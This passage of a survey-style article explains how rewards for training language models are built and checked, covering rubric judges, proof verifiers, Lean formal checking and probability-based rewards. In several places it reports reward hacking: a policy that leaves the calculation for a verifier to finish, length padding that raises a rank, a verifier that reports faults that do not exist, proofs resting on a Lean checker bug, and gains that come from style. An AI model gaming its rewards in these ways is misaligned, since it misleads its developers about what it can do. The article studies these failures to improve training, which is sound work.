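The three versions were equally accurate on ordinary responses, at about 95%, so testing accuracy on those alone would not have shown the difference. The program's benefit is modest, because the language model still has to find the value and can be misled while doing so. The benefit would probably be smaller still for an essay, because the things a program can check, such as a date, a word count or a quotation, usually account for only a few of the marks.

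### Comparing answers in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give each a mark out of 25. Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to model judges. Their system picks one response in a group at random as an anchor and compares each of the others with it, so a group of 8 needs 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

For each comparison, the judge first lists the differences between the two responses and then writes weighted criteria about those differences. It scores each criterion from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to 2 (much better), and the reward is the weighted average:

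$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the anchor is the history answer that misdates the treaty, and another answer has the right date and covers the army but omits the question of blame. The judge might give it +1 for accuracy (weight 3), −2 for omitting blame (weight 4) and +1 for the army (weight 3). The reward is $(3 - 8 + 3)/10 = -0.2$, so this answer is slightly worse than the anchor. The system can also add or subtract points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

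On four benchmarks of how well judges predict which of two responses is better, the same judge averaged 89.4% when it marked responses in pairs and 86.1% when it marked them singly. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba also trained one of the company's in-house models with three kinds of reward, keeping everything else the same.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | JudgeMark-v2 | Average of the other four |
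|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that gives a single score | 68.4 | 43.8 | 74.6 |
| Rubric, responses marked singly | 69.4 | 49.4 | 74.4 |
| Rubric, responses compared in pairs | 71.3 | 54.4 | 75.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from JudgeMark-v2. On the other four benchmarks together, pairwise comparison gained about one point over the reward model, and marking responses one at a time gained nothing. Several of these benchmarks test instruction following or factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy's essays improved.

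Pairwise comparison also introduces inconsistency, because the judge writes new criteria for each pair. One response may earn +0.5 for accuracy and another +0.5 for style. GRPO then treats the two as equally good, although the judge never compared them with each other.

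## How are proofs graded?

Unlike an essay, a proof is either valid or invalid, at least in principle. But the question already states the conclusion, so a checker has no final answer to compare. Developers can have a language model read the proof and mark it as an examiner would. Or the model being trained can write the proof in a formal language, and a small program can check every step. Language models still mark individual olympiad proofs less reliably than experts do. The formal checker almost never errs about the proof it receives, but if the exam question was mistranslated into the formal language, the proof may be of a different statement.

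### A true conclusion from an invalid step

Suppose an exam asks for a proof that an integer $n$ is even whenever $n^2$ is even, and a student writes:

> Let $n$ be even, so $n = 2k$ for some integer $k$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2$, which is even. So whenever $n^2$ is even, $n$ is even.

The algebra is right and the last sentence is true, but the student assumed what they had to prove. The argument shows that even numbers have even squares, which is the converse. A valid proof could start from an odd number, $n = 2k + 1$. Its square, $4k^2 + 4k + 1$, is odd, so an even square can only come from an even number.

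A rule that checked only the conclusion would pass both proofs, so the policy would have no reason to learn the valid one.

Problems with short answers can hide the same weakness. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a Google DeepMind paper, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models on olympiad problems, some requiring short answers and others requiring proofs. Grok 4 gave the correct short answer to 73.1% of 400 problems, but experts gave its proofs 46.7% of the marks on a basic set and 18.6% on an advanced one. The short-answer and proof sets contain different problems, so lucky or badly justified answers explain only part of the gap.

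### A verifier that has to find real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a DeepSeek model that learns to write proofs in ordinary language from a verifier's marks. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It writes a report on any faults and gives one of three marks:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details
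- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The student's proof above should get 0. The valid proof might get 0.5 if it didn't explain why $4k^2 + 4k + 1$ is odd.

To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests on the Art of Problem Solving website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians marked a random sample of them. If the expert's mark is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its report follows the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 therefore gets half the maximum reward.

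When the expert's mark is 0, this reward scheme gives the verifier full reward for a 0 even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. For example, the verifier could reject the student's proof by claiming that $4k^2$ might be odd. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It scores each report on whether the faults are real and justify the mark, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that score.

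With this addition, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the 0.96 comes from the meta-verifier, whose ratings the verifier had trained on.

### Training the prover

The model that writes the proofs, the prover, also marks its own work. Its reward weights the verifier's mark for the proof at 0.76 and the score for the self-assessment at 0.24. The self-assessment scores well if it matches the verifier's mark and reports real faults. The table shows the rewards, assuming the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

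| Verifier's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives some reward for labeling its own failed proof as failed, but much more for fixing it. Shao and colleagues added this self-assessment because the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

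As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers produced these without human markers. The verifier wrote several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every fault listed in them. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed no faults in any report, the proof got a mark of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

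Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. If every report misses a fault, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier may learn to accept that fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a different verifier that also had no reference answers. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger.

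The finished prover took three competitions, and experts marked its best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. This result is better evidence than the team's comparison on 91 school competition problems, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its own verifier marked the answers in that comparison.

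The scores also depended on a lot of computation. For each problem, the prover wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each one, or 4,096 reports before the first revision. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't separate the contributions of the search, the meta-verifier and the underlying model, so the results show that the whole system works but not which parts are necessary.

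### Agreement with expert markers

Luong and colleagues also published IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to hard olympiad problems with marks out of 7 from human experts. A model reads only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

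The same paper reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between scores from an automatic grader and scores from experts. These correlations are based on the average scores of 14 models, each over 30 problems, and mistakes on individual proofs can cancel out in an average. Accuracy on single proofs matters more in training, where each proof gets its own reward. Although the grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines, it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unusual proofs.

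Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1.

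Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one point on 85%, so a one-point difference between two proofs is weak evidence that one is better, even when a person does the marking. No model reached a kappa of 0.70 under ordinary prompting, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

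Ospanov and colleagues studied four models in more detail, and most gave marks that were too high, which is more dangerous for training than marks that are too low. They tried to correct this with MABGrader, in which the model first writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, and an algorithm directs more ratings to marks that look promising or have had few ratings. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. The bias is the average number of points by which the model's marks exceed the experts'.

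| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Bias, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped the weaker graders most. Kimi K2.5's marks became about right on average but still agreed poorly with the experts' marks on individual proofs. The method needs a reference solution. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences in the table mean little. Errors hidden inside an official solution may also be harder to spot than those in a typical model's proof.

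Grading a proof as pass or fail is easier to get right than giving it a mark out of 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models agree with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. The top cheap model varied between samples and benchmarks, and neither majority voting nor requiring unanimity was clearly the best way to combine verdicts.

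None of these tests measures whether a grader stays reliable when a policy trains on its marks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. After training, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, so the gain came partly from style. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system that uses existing models to solve competition problems, suggests treating any gap between automatic and expert marks as a possible sign of reward hacking. The gap was small for its own system when experts marked the proofs without seeing the automatic scores.

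### What a formal checker guarantees

Formal checking removes the need to judge whether an argument is convincing. Someone first translates the problem into a language such as Lean, in which every statement has one exact meaning. The problem about even squares becomes:

`theorem even_of_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n`

Here $n$ is an integer, $h$ is the assumption that $n^2$ is even, and the conclusion to prove is that $n$ is even. The prover then writes a proof in Lean. A small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the assumptions, definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. The student's proof would fail because nothing in the theorem allows the step "let $n$ be even".

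If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. But the kernel has no access to the exam question. If the translator had swapped the assumption and the conclusion, the student's argument would pass because it is a valid proof of the converse.

When a theorem-proving system writes its own Lean proof for an exam question, the proof shows that the theorem is true, which everyone already knew from the question. It doesn't show that a student's written argument works. To check that, someone would have to translate the student's argument into Lean as well as the theorem, without repairing gaps in the argument. Formal checking therefore suits a policy that writes Lean directly better than one that is learning to write proofs for people.

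### Errors in the translated problems

The most detailed evidence on bad translations comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these sets, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. The ratio of these numbers can't be read as the share of faulty problems, because most findings are warnings, one problem can trigger several findings, and the same problem can appear in several versions.

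The checks formally proved the defect in 398 findings, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem. But half of these (199) come from a single set, ProverBench, and concern the use of unproven assumptions. The audit found counterexamples in 79 cases.

Some of the errors would be easy to miss when reading the Lean version:

- **A missing condition.** A linear algebra exercise specifies a finite-dimensional space, but the translation allows any space.
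- **A missing part.** A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the translation includes only the inequality.
- **Different arithmetic.** In Lean's natural numbers, $2 - 3 = 0$, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from an exam can therefore change its meaning.
- **Contradictory assumptions.** An earlier translation of a combinatorics problem had assumptions that could never all hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

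During training, if a translation is too weak, the policy is rewarded for proving an easier theorem, which is a false positive for the exam question. If the translation is false, every response scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

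A strong prover can also expose a bad translation that people have missed. The audit describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Language models can help find translation errors but can't yet replace people. On 92 problems selected for testing, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

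The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a command called `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but a model can learn to trigger this sort of error during training.

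### The pipeline with 84.5% precision

Gupta and Joshi's survey also cites a translation pipeline with a precision of 84.5%. The figure comes from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used Lean to check final answers to mathematics questions without reference answers. The 84.5% is the precision of the whole pipeline, so it isn't the share of translations that were correct.

The policy answers each question 8 times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate answer. The pipeline translates the question and candidate answer into a Lean statement, checks that the translation is consistent with the original, and searches for a proof. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1. The pipeline does not check the working in those responses.

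| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Language model as judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

If both graded the same candidates, then for every 100 correct ones, the Lean pipeline would accept 88, plus about 16 wrong ones, and the judge would accept 96, plus about 31 wrong ones. Lean would accept about half as many wrong answers, but 16 is still a lot for a method whose final step is a mathematical proof. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the stages before the kernel. Rule checkers, which have a reference answer, accept far fewer wrong answers on ordinary mathematics questions.

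The pipeline still worked well as a reward. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 over nine benchmarks when trained with it, the same as with rewards based on reference answers. With the judge as the reward, it averaged 41.6. Two smaller models trained with the pipeline also came close to or slightly exceeded their scores with reference answers.

Failing to find a proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, so the researchers also had to decide how to reward unproven answers. When they rewarded the most common answer anyway, Qwen2.5-7B's average dropped to 34.2. When they gave no reward, it was 43.2, close to the 43.9 from their own method, which slightly penalises the most common answer and gives the others small rewards or penalties.

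### Which exams can formal checking reach?

| | Language model reads the proof | Kernel checks a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One model call per verdict, but hard proofs may need dozens | Little for the check itself, potentially a lot for translation and proof search |
| Coverage | Any written argument, though reliability varies | Problems that someone can state precisely with the available definitions |
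| Typical errors | Accepting a plausible but invalid step, or rejecting an unusual valid one | Checking the wrong statement, or finding no proof of a true one |
| Partial credit | Possible, but individual marks are noisy | None, unless the developer splits the problem into smaller theorems |

Both methods can now handle very hard problems. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 IMO, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 did in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level, but it used a lot of computation.

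For exams, formal checking is mainly an option in pure mathematics. The sets in the audit include competition problems, combinatorics, and university exercises in linear algebra and analysis. Coverage is uneven because translators must define any concept that Lean's mathematical library lacks. For olympiad geometry, researchers have also used a separate specialised language.

Formal checking should also work for exercises in formal logic and proofs that an algorithm is correct, since engineers already use similar tools to verify software. In physics or economics, a proof checker could check the derivation of a result from a set of equations, but not whether those equations describe the pulley or the market in the question, and an examiner would usually give marks for choosing the right equations too. Formal checking can't mark a history or law essay, because the essay has no formal statement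 to prove.

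## Can the probability of the reference answer serve as the reward?

It can for short answers. The policy reasons about a question, and the training code then measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. The higher the probability, the higher the reward. The method needs a reference answer but no checker. On short answers, it usually works at least as well as a rule or a small model verifier. On answers as long as a proof, it has shown little or no advantage over training the model to write the reference answer.

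### From exact match to a probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from the ordinary one. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the policy's reasoning, $y$ the answer it then writes and $y^*$ the reference answer. The probability that the policy writes $y$ after reasoning $z$ is $\pi(y \mid x, z)$. If a checker gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for the reasoning is

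$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference answer. The code can therefore place the reference answer after the reasoning and compute its probability in one pass through the model, instead of sampling an answer and checking it. Zhou and colleagues call this method VeriFree.

Like the soft reward from a model verifier, this probability has the same average as a 0-or-1 reward but doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the updates are never noisier than with a checker. The policy can also learn from a group in which every response fails, because the probabilities nearly always differ from response to response.

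The two rewards are equal only if exactly one string counts as correct. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and 1.6 is also right:

| Reasoning | Probability of "8/5" | Probability of "1.6" | Expected reward from a perfect checker | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Second attempt | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The second attempt is more likely to end in a correct answer, but VeriFree gives it a much lower reward.

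### A reference answer with three tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the product is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and the average token probability is 0.8. The product falls to about 0.001 with 30 such tokens and about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ with 100, while the average stays at 0.8.

VeriFree compares rewards within a group as RLOO does. When all the rewards are close to zero, so are their differences, and the policy learns almost nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the scale, but one slightly better response would then dominate its group, because raising each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.82 multiplies the product for a 100-token answer by about 12. Zhou and colleagues avoid long answers by training only on questions whose reference answers have fewer than seven tokens.

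*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average instead. Its example compares two attempts that differ only in the first token's probability. The table adds the corresponding values for two other methods, JEPO and NOVER.

| Measure | Probabilities 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Probabilities 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Average (RLPR) | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Logarithm of the product (JEPO) | −5.07 | −3.46 |
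| Perplexity (NOVER, before a length adjustment) | 5.41 | 3.17 |

The product rises fivefold and the average hardly changes. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the product in their own training, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. (Their formula for the product takes its $n$th root, which would remove most of the effect of length, but their examples use the plain product. It isn't clear which one they tested.)

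### How RLPR, JEPO and NOVER differ

RLPR also subtracts a baseline, which is the average token probability of the reference answer when the policy doesn't reason first. If the average is 0.55 with reasoning and 0.40 without, the reward is 0.15. Negative results become 0. The baseline is the same for every response to a question, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Its only remaining effect within a group is to give the same reward of 0 to all reasoning that made the answer less probable. RLPR drops questions whose rewards vary little, using a threshold that moves during training. Removing the baseline lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 2.9.

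*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced JEPO, which uses the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. For a 100-token answer at 0.8 per token, the logarithm is −22.3, and at 0.82 it is −19.8, so improvements remain visible however small the probability is. In its main version, JEPO scores a group of responses by the logarithm of the average probability they give the reference answer, and credits each response with how much it changes that score. If four responses give the reference answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.175. Without the first response it would be 0.1, so that response gets $\ln(0.175/0.1) = 0.56$. Each of the others gets −0.13.

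JEPO also trains the policy directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach the policy to give answers that don't match its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO still trains the policy to write 6. VeriFree has a similar term but weights it by the answer's probability, which would be close to zero here. For JEPO's term, Tang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 or less worked best for short mathematics answers and a weight of about 1 for long ones.

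*NOVER* (2025) scores each response by the perplexity of the reference answer, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so lower is better. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the perplexities, which are then converted to ranks within the group. Only the best response gets a reward if the question has an objectively correct answer, while for open questions every response gets a reward based on its rank.

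NOVER's adjustment for the length of the reasoning lets padding alone improve a response's rank. It divides the logarithm of the perplexity by $1 + \ln(\text{number of reasoning tokens})$, so a perplexity of 5.41 becomes 1.35 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.24 after 1,000. A separate reward for responses that beat longer ones on perplexity works against this. In some runs without that reward, the policy wrote ever longer, garbled text. *NOVER* attributes the failure to a growing mismatch between the policy and the model that scores it, but the length adjustment may have contributed.

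### Comparisons with rules and model verifiers

The table shows accuracy in percent. RLPR's figures are averages over seven benchmarks, four of general reasoning and three of mathematics.

| Method, base model and test | Before training | Rule | Model verifier | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| RLPR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seven benchmarks | 35.6 | 38.5 | – | 42.3 |
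| RLPR, Gemma-2-2B-it, seven benchmarks | 19.9 | 25.3 | – | 26.0 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | – | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | – | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | – | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| NOVER, Qwen2.5-7B, WebInstruct | 20.7 | – | 30.0 | 36.6 |

RLPR trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and VeriFree on about 61,000 from many subjects. Both sets come from WebInstruct. NOVER trained on only 2,000 questions from that dataset. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests across many subjects.

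The probability reward was ahead in every row but one, though sometimes by a point or less. RLPR's clearest gain over a rule was 3.8 points, with Llama. With Qwen2.5-7B the gain was only 1.0, perhaps because wrong rewards do little harm to Qwen models. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree and got an average of 49.4, lower than with either the rule or the model verifier.

All the model verifiers in the table are versions of general-verifier, the small model that accepted about a third of wrong answers in Li and colleagues' test. In *NOVER*'s experiment, the policy learned to write only the first steps of a solution, and the verifier finished the calculation and accepted the answer. A policy trained directly on the reference answers scored 33.5%, higher than the one trained with the verifier. Zhou and colleagues' verifier run also penalized answers longer or shorter than the reference,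 which may have hurt its results. None of these comparisons includes a more robust verifier such as xVerify.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward without training on it. People marked eight responses to each of 100 questions, 50 of which were mathematical. The researchers then measured AUC, the chance that a correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. On general questions the rule scored 0.61 and general-verifier 0.69, while RLPR's reward did at least 20% better than general-verifier. For a 0-or-1 reward, AUC equals $(1 + J)/2$, so the rule's $J$ was only about 0.22. The comparison slightly favours RLPR, because general-verifier's 0-or-1 verdicts produced more ties than a soft reward from it would have.

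Tang and colleagues found that JEPO roughly matched training with a symbolic checker on mathematics, where rules work well. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH, and the larger model reached about 70% on the test set with JEPO, slightly more than with the checker. They then trained the larger model on about 22,000 harder questions, at least 40% of which the checker couldn't handle. JEPO improved more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning when measured by the checker alone, but it came out slightly ahead when a language model also rechecked the rejected answers, especially on the questions that the checker couldn't handle. Using JEPO only for groups in which no response passed the checker seemed to combine the strengths of both methods.

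### Long and open answers

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that the VeriFree and RLPR experiments used only short answers, of around 10 words. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of longer answers in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on two mathematics datasets with short answers, one dataset of general instructions with long answers, and one of proofs.

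On short answers, all the probability rewards did slightly better than an ordinary correctness reward. On long answers, the model learned nothing with VeriFree's reward, as expected from the arithmetic above. Only rewards based on the logarithm of the probability worked in every setting, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses one.

When the reference answers were long, even using the logarithm of their probability as the reward only matched ordinary fine-tuning on them. The model's reasoning became very short early in training and stayed that way, so the method had in effect turned into fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with a reward for length and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but both lowered performance.

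Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs, where JEPO raised the probability of the reference proofs in a test set more than fine-tuning did, for both sizes of Llama. But when they removed the term that trains the policy directly on the reference proof, the policy learned much less, which suggests that much of the gain again came from fine-tuning. They also didn't have anyone mark proofs that the policy wrote, and a policy can assign a higher probability to a textbook proof without getting any better at writing valid proofs of its own.

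One open-ended task in *NOVER* is writing short stories that explain social situations to autistic children. Training on reference stories raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 24.2% to 50.8%, but the standard instruction-tuned version scored 67.7%. In a variant without reference stories, the policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward depended on how probable a rubric-based assessment was, given the story. This raised the score to 64.4%, and people comparing 100 examples preferred these stories on every criterion. In this variant, the probability reward works more like a rubric judge and could presumably be fooled in similar ways.

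### Correct answers in other words

The reference answer to the *Tao Te Ching* question is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding", and a rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A probability reward doesn't depend on how the policy words its final answer, because the code replaces that answer with the reference answer. The policy's reasoning earns credit if it makes the reference answer more probable than the reasoning in other attempts does, and sound reasoning about Laozi would probably do this.

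The probability of the reference answer works less well as a reward when the reasoning uses a different term for the same thing. If the reasoning calls the mitral valve the "bicuspid valve", the policy will probably write "bicuspid" again in its answer. The reference answer "mitral valve" may then be less probable than it would be after vague reasoning that never identified the valve.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting several correct forms of each answer in a mathematics set. Training Qwen3-1.7B on all the forms helped only slightly. But mathematics answers have far fewer acceptable forms than explanations do, so using only one form could do much more harm elsewhere. In principle, the reward could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but Tang and colleagues point out that nobody can list them all. *DARL* (2026) proposes a verifier-free method that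 encourages varied answers.

### Common words in the average

The Laozi answer depends almost entirely on the word "denies". Suppose each of the eight words is one token. "Denies" has a probability of 0.60 after correct reasoning and 0.05 after wrong reasoning, and the other seven words average 0.70 in both cases. RLPR's averages are then 0.69 and 0.62. The wrong reasoning scores nearly as high because the model computes each token's probability given the earlier reference tokens. For example, "role" is easy to predict after "denies the decisive", even if the model's reasoning was wrong.

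Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the 0.07 gap, but also the noise. If the style of the correct reasoning lowered the probabilities of the other seven words from 0.70 to 0.62, the gap would disappear. RLPR's baseline doesn't help, because it is the same for right and wrong reasoning.

The logarithm handles this example better. The change in "denies" adds $\ln(0.60/0.05) \approx 2.5$, while the change in the other seven words subtracts only about 0.9. However, one unusual word in the reference answer can then dominate the reward, which is the problem that Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

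### The policy's own confidence

The same model writes the reasoning and supplies the probability of the reference answer, so memorising the answer can raise its reward without improving its reasoning. Tang and colleagues saw signs of this on MATH when they gave too much weight to the term that trains the model on the reference answer.

The usual defence of this reward is that the reference answer is fixed, so the policy can't earn a reward by being confident in a wrong answer. There is also no obvious reason why meaningless text that fools a model verifier would make a reference answer such as "mitral valve" more probable. Zhou and colleagues also found that the policy's average confidence in the reference answer rose with its accuracy on MMLU-Pro during training, with a correlation of 0.82. This correlation is weak evidence, because two quantities that both improve during training will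 correlate even if neither is a good measure of the other.

The reward also has to separate good reasoning from bad within a group of attempts, and it seems to do this less well when the reasoning is long. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, compared attempts that ended in right and wrong answers on two tests. As the reasoning grew longer, the probability of the reference answer became more similar after right and wrong attempts, and the rewards within each group varied less. GRPO then amplifies differences that are only weakly related to quality.

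Yu and colleagues reported almost no correlation between RLPR's reward and response length. The two findings are compatible because the rewards for right and wrong attempts can converge without changing the average reward.

Kao and colleagues' remedy is to choose questions that are likely to produce varied rewards and to penalise unnecessarily long reasoning when the rewards converge. It beat RLPR by up to 4.0 points on six of seven benchmarks. But the penalty discourages long reasoning, which some hard questions need.

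## Can open questions be rewritten so that a rule can check them?

In mathematics, a language model can rewrite many open questions so that the answer is a single number, which a rule can check. In one experiment, policies learned nearly as much from such questions as from ones with more complicated answers. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to check, but policies learn less from them. Outside mathematics, rewriting can make open questions easier to grade, but the grader usually still has to be a language model.

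### Discarding what a rule can't check

The simplest approach is to keep only the suitable questions. Suppose an exam asks students to solve $2x + 3 = 11$, to pick the prime number from four options, to find a circle's radius and then its area, and to prove that $n$ is even whenever $n^2$ is even. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that would keep only the first question. Xu and colleagues used the Big-Math dataset for their audit of rejected answers.

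They started with 643,374 problems from nine sources. Their filters flagged:

- 117,018 multiple-choice questions
- 87,984 questions with several parts
- 40,509 proofs
- 5,375 yes-or-no questions and 949 true-or-false questions

Some problems matched more than one filter. Other filters removed duplicates and, for most sources, problems that two Llama models never answered correctly. 204,112 problems (32%) remained.

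The filters changed the mix of problems as well as the number. Orca-Math, a set of primary school word problems written by a language model, grew from 24% of the collection to 41%. Chinese school exams shrank from 43% to 31%, and olympiad problems from 23% to 16%. Format explains part of this, since 35% of the Chinese school problems were multiple choice and 20% of the olympiad problems were proofs. Dropping problems that the Llama models couldn't solve also shifted the mix towards easy ones.

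Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, filtered much more heavily to build the multi-subject set WebInstruct-Verified. They began with about 5 million entries from the web and kept those with a clear human-written answer on the original page. A language model then picked out about 1 million questions with short, verifiable answers. Finally, they dropped mathematics questions below university level and any questions that another model got right in all eight attempts or in none. This left about 230,000 questions, or one for every 22 original entries.

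Removing the easier mathematics was meant to stop the subject from dominating the set, and the wider mix seems to have helped. Training on all subjects rather than mathematics alone raised SuperGPQA scores by 4.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Pro the gains were about 2 points. Both tests are multiple choice, so they can't measure what a model loses when its training set contains no essays or long explanations.

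### Asking for an integer

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a way to keep questions whose answers are awkward to parse. A language model rewrites each question so that the answer is an integer, as in the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For example:

- **Before:** Find the positive solution of $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$. The answer is $\frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2}$.
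- **After:** The positive solution of $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$ is $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive integers and $c$ is as small as possible. Find $a + b + c$. The answer is 8.

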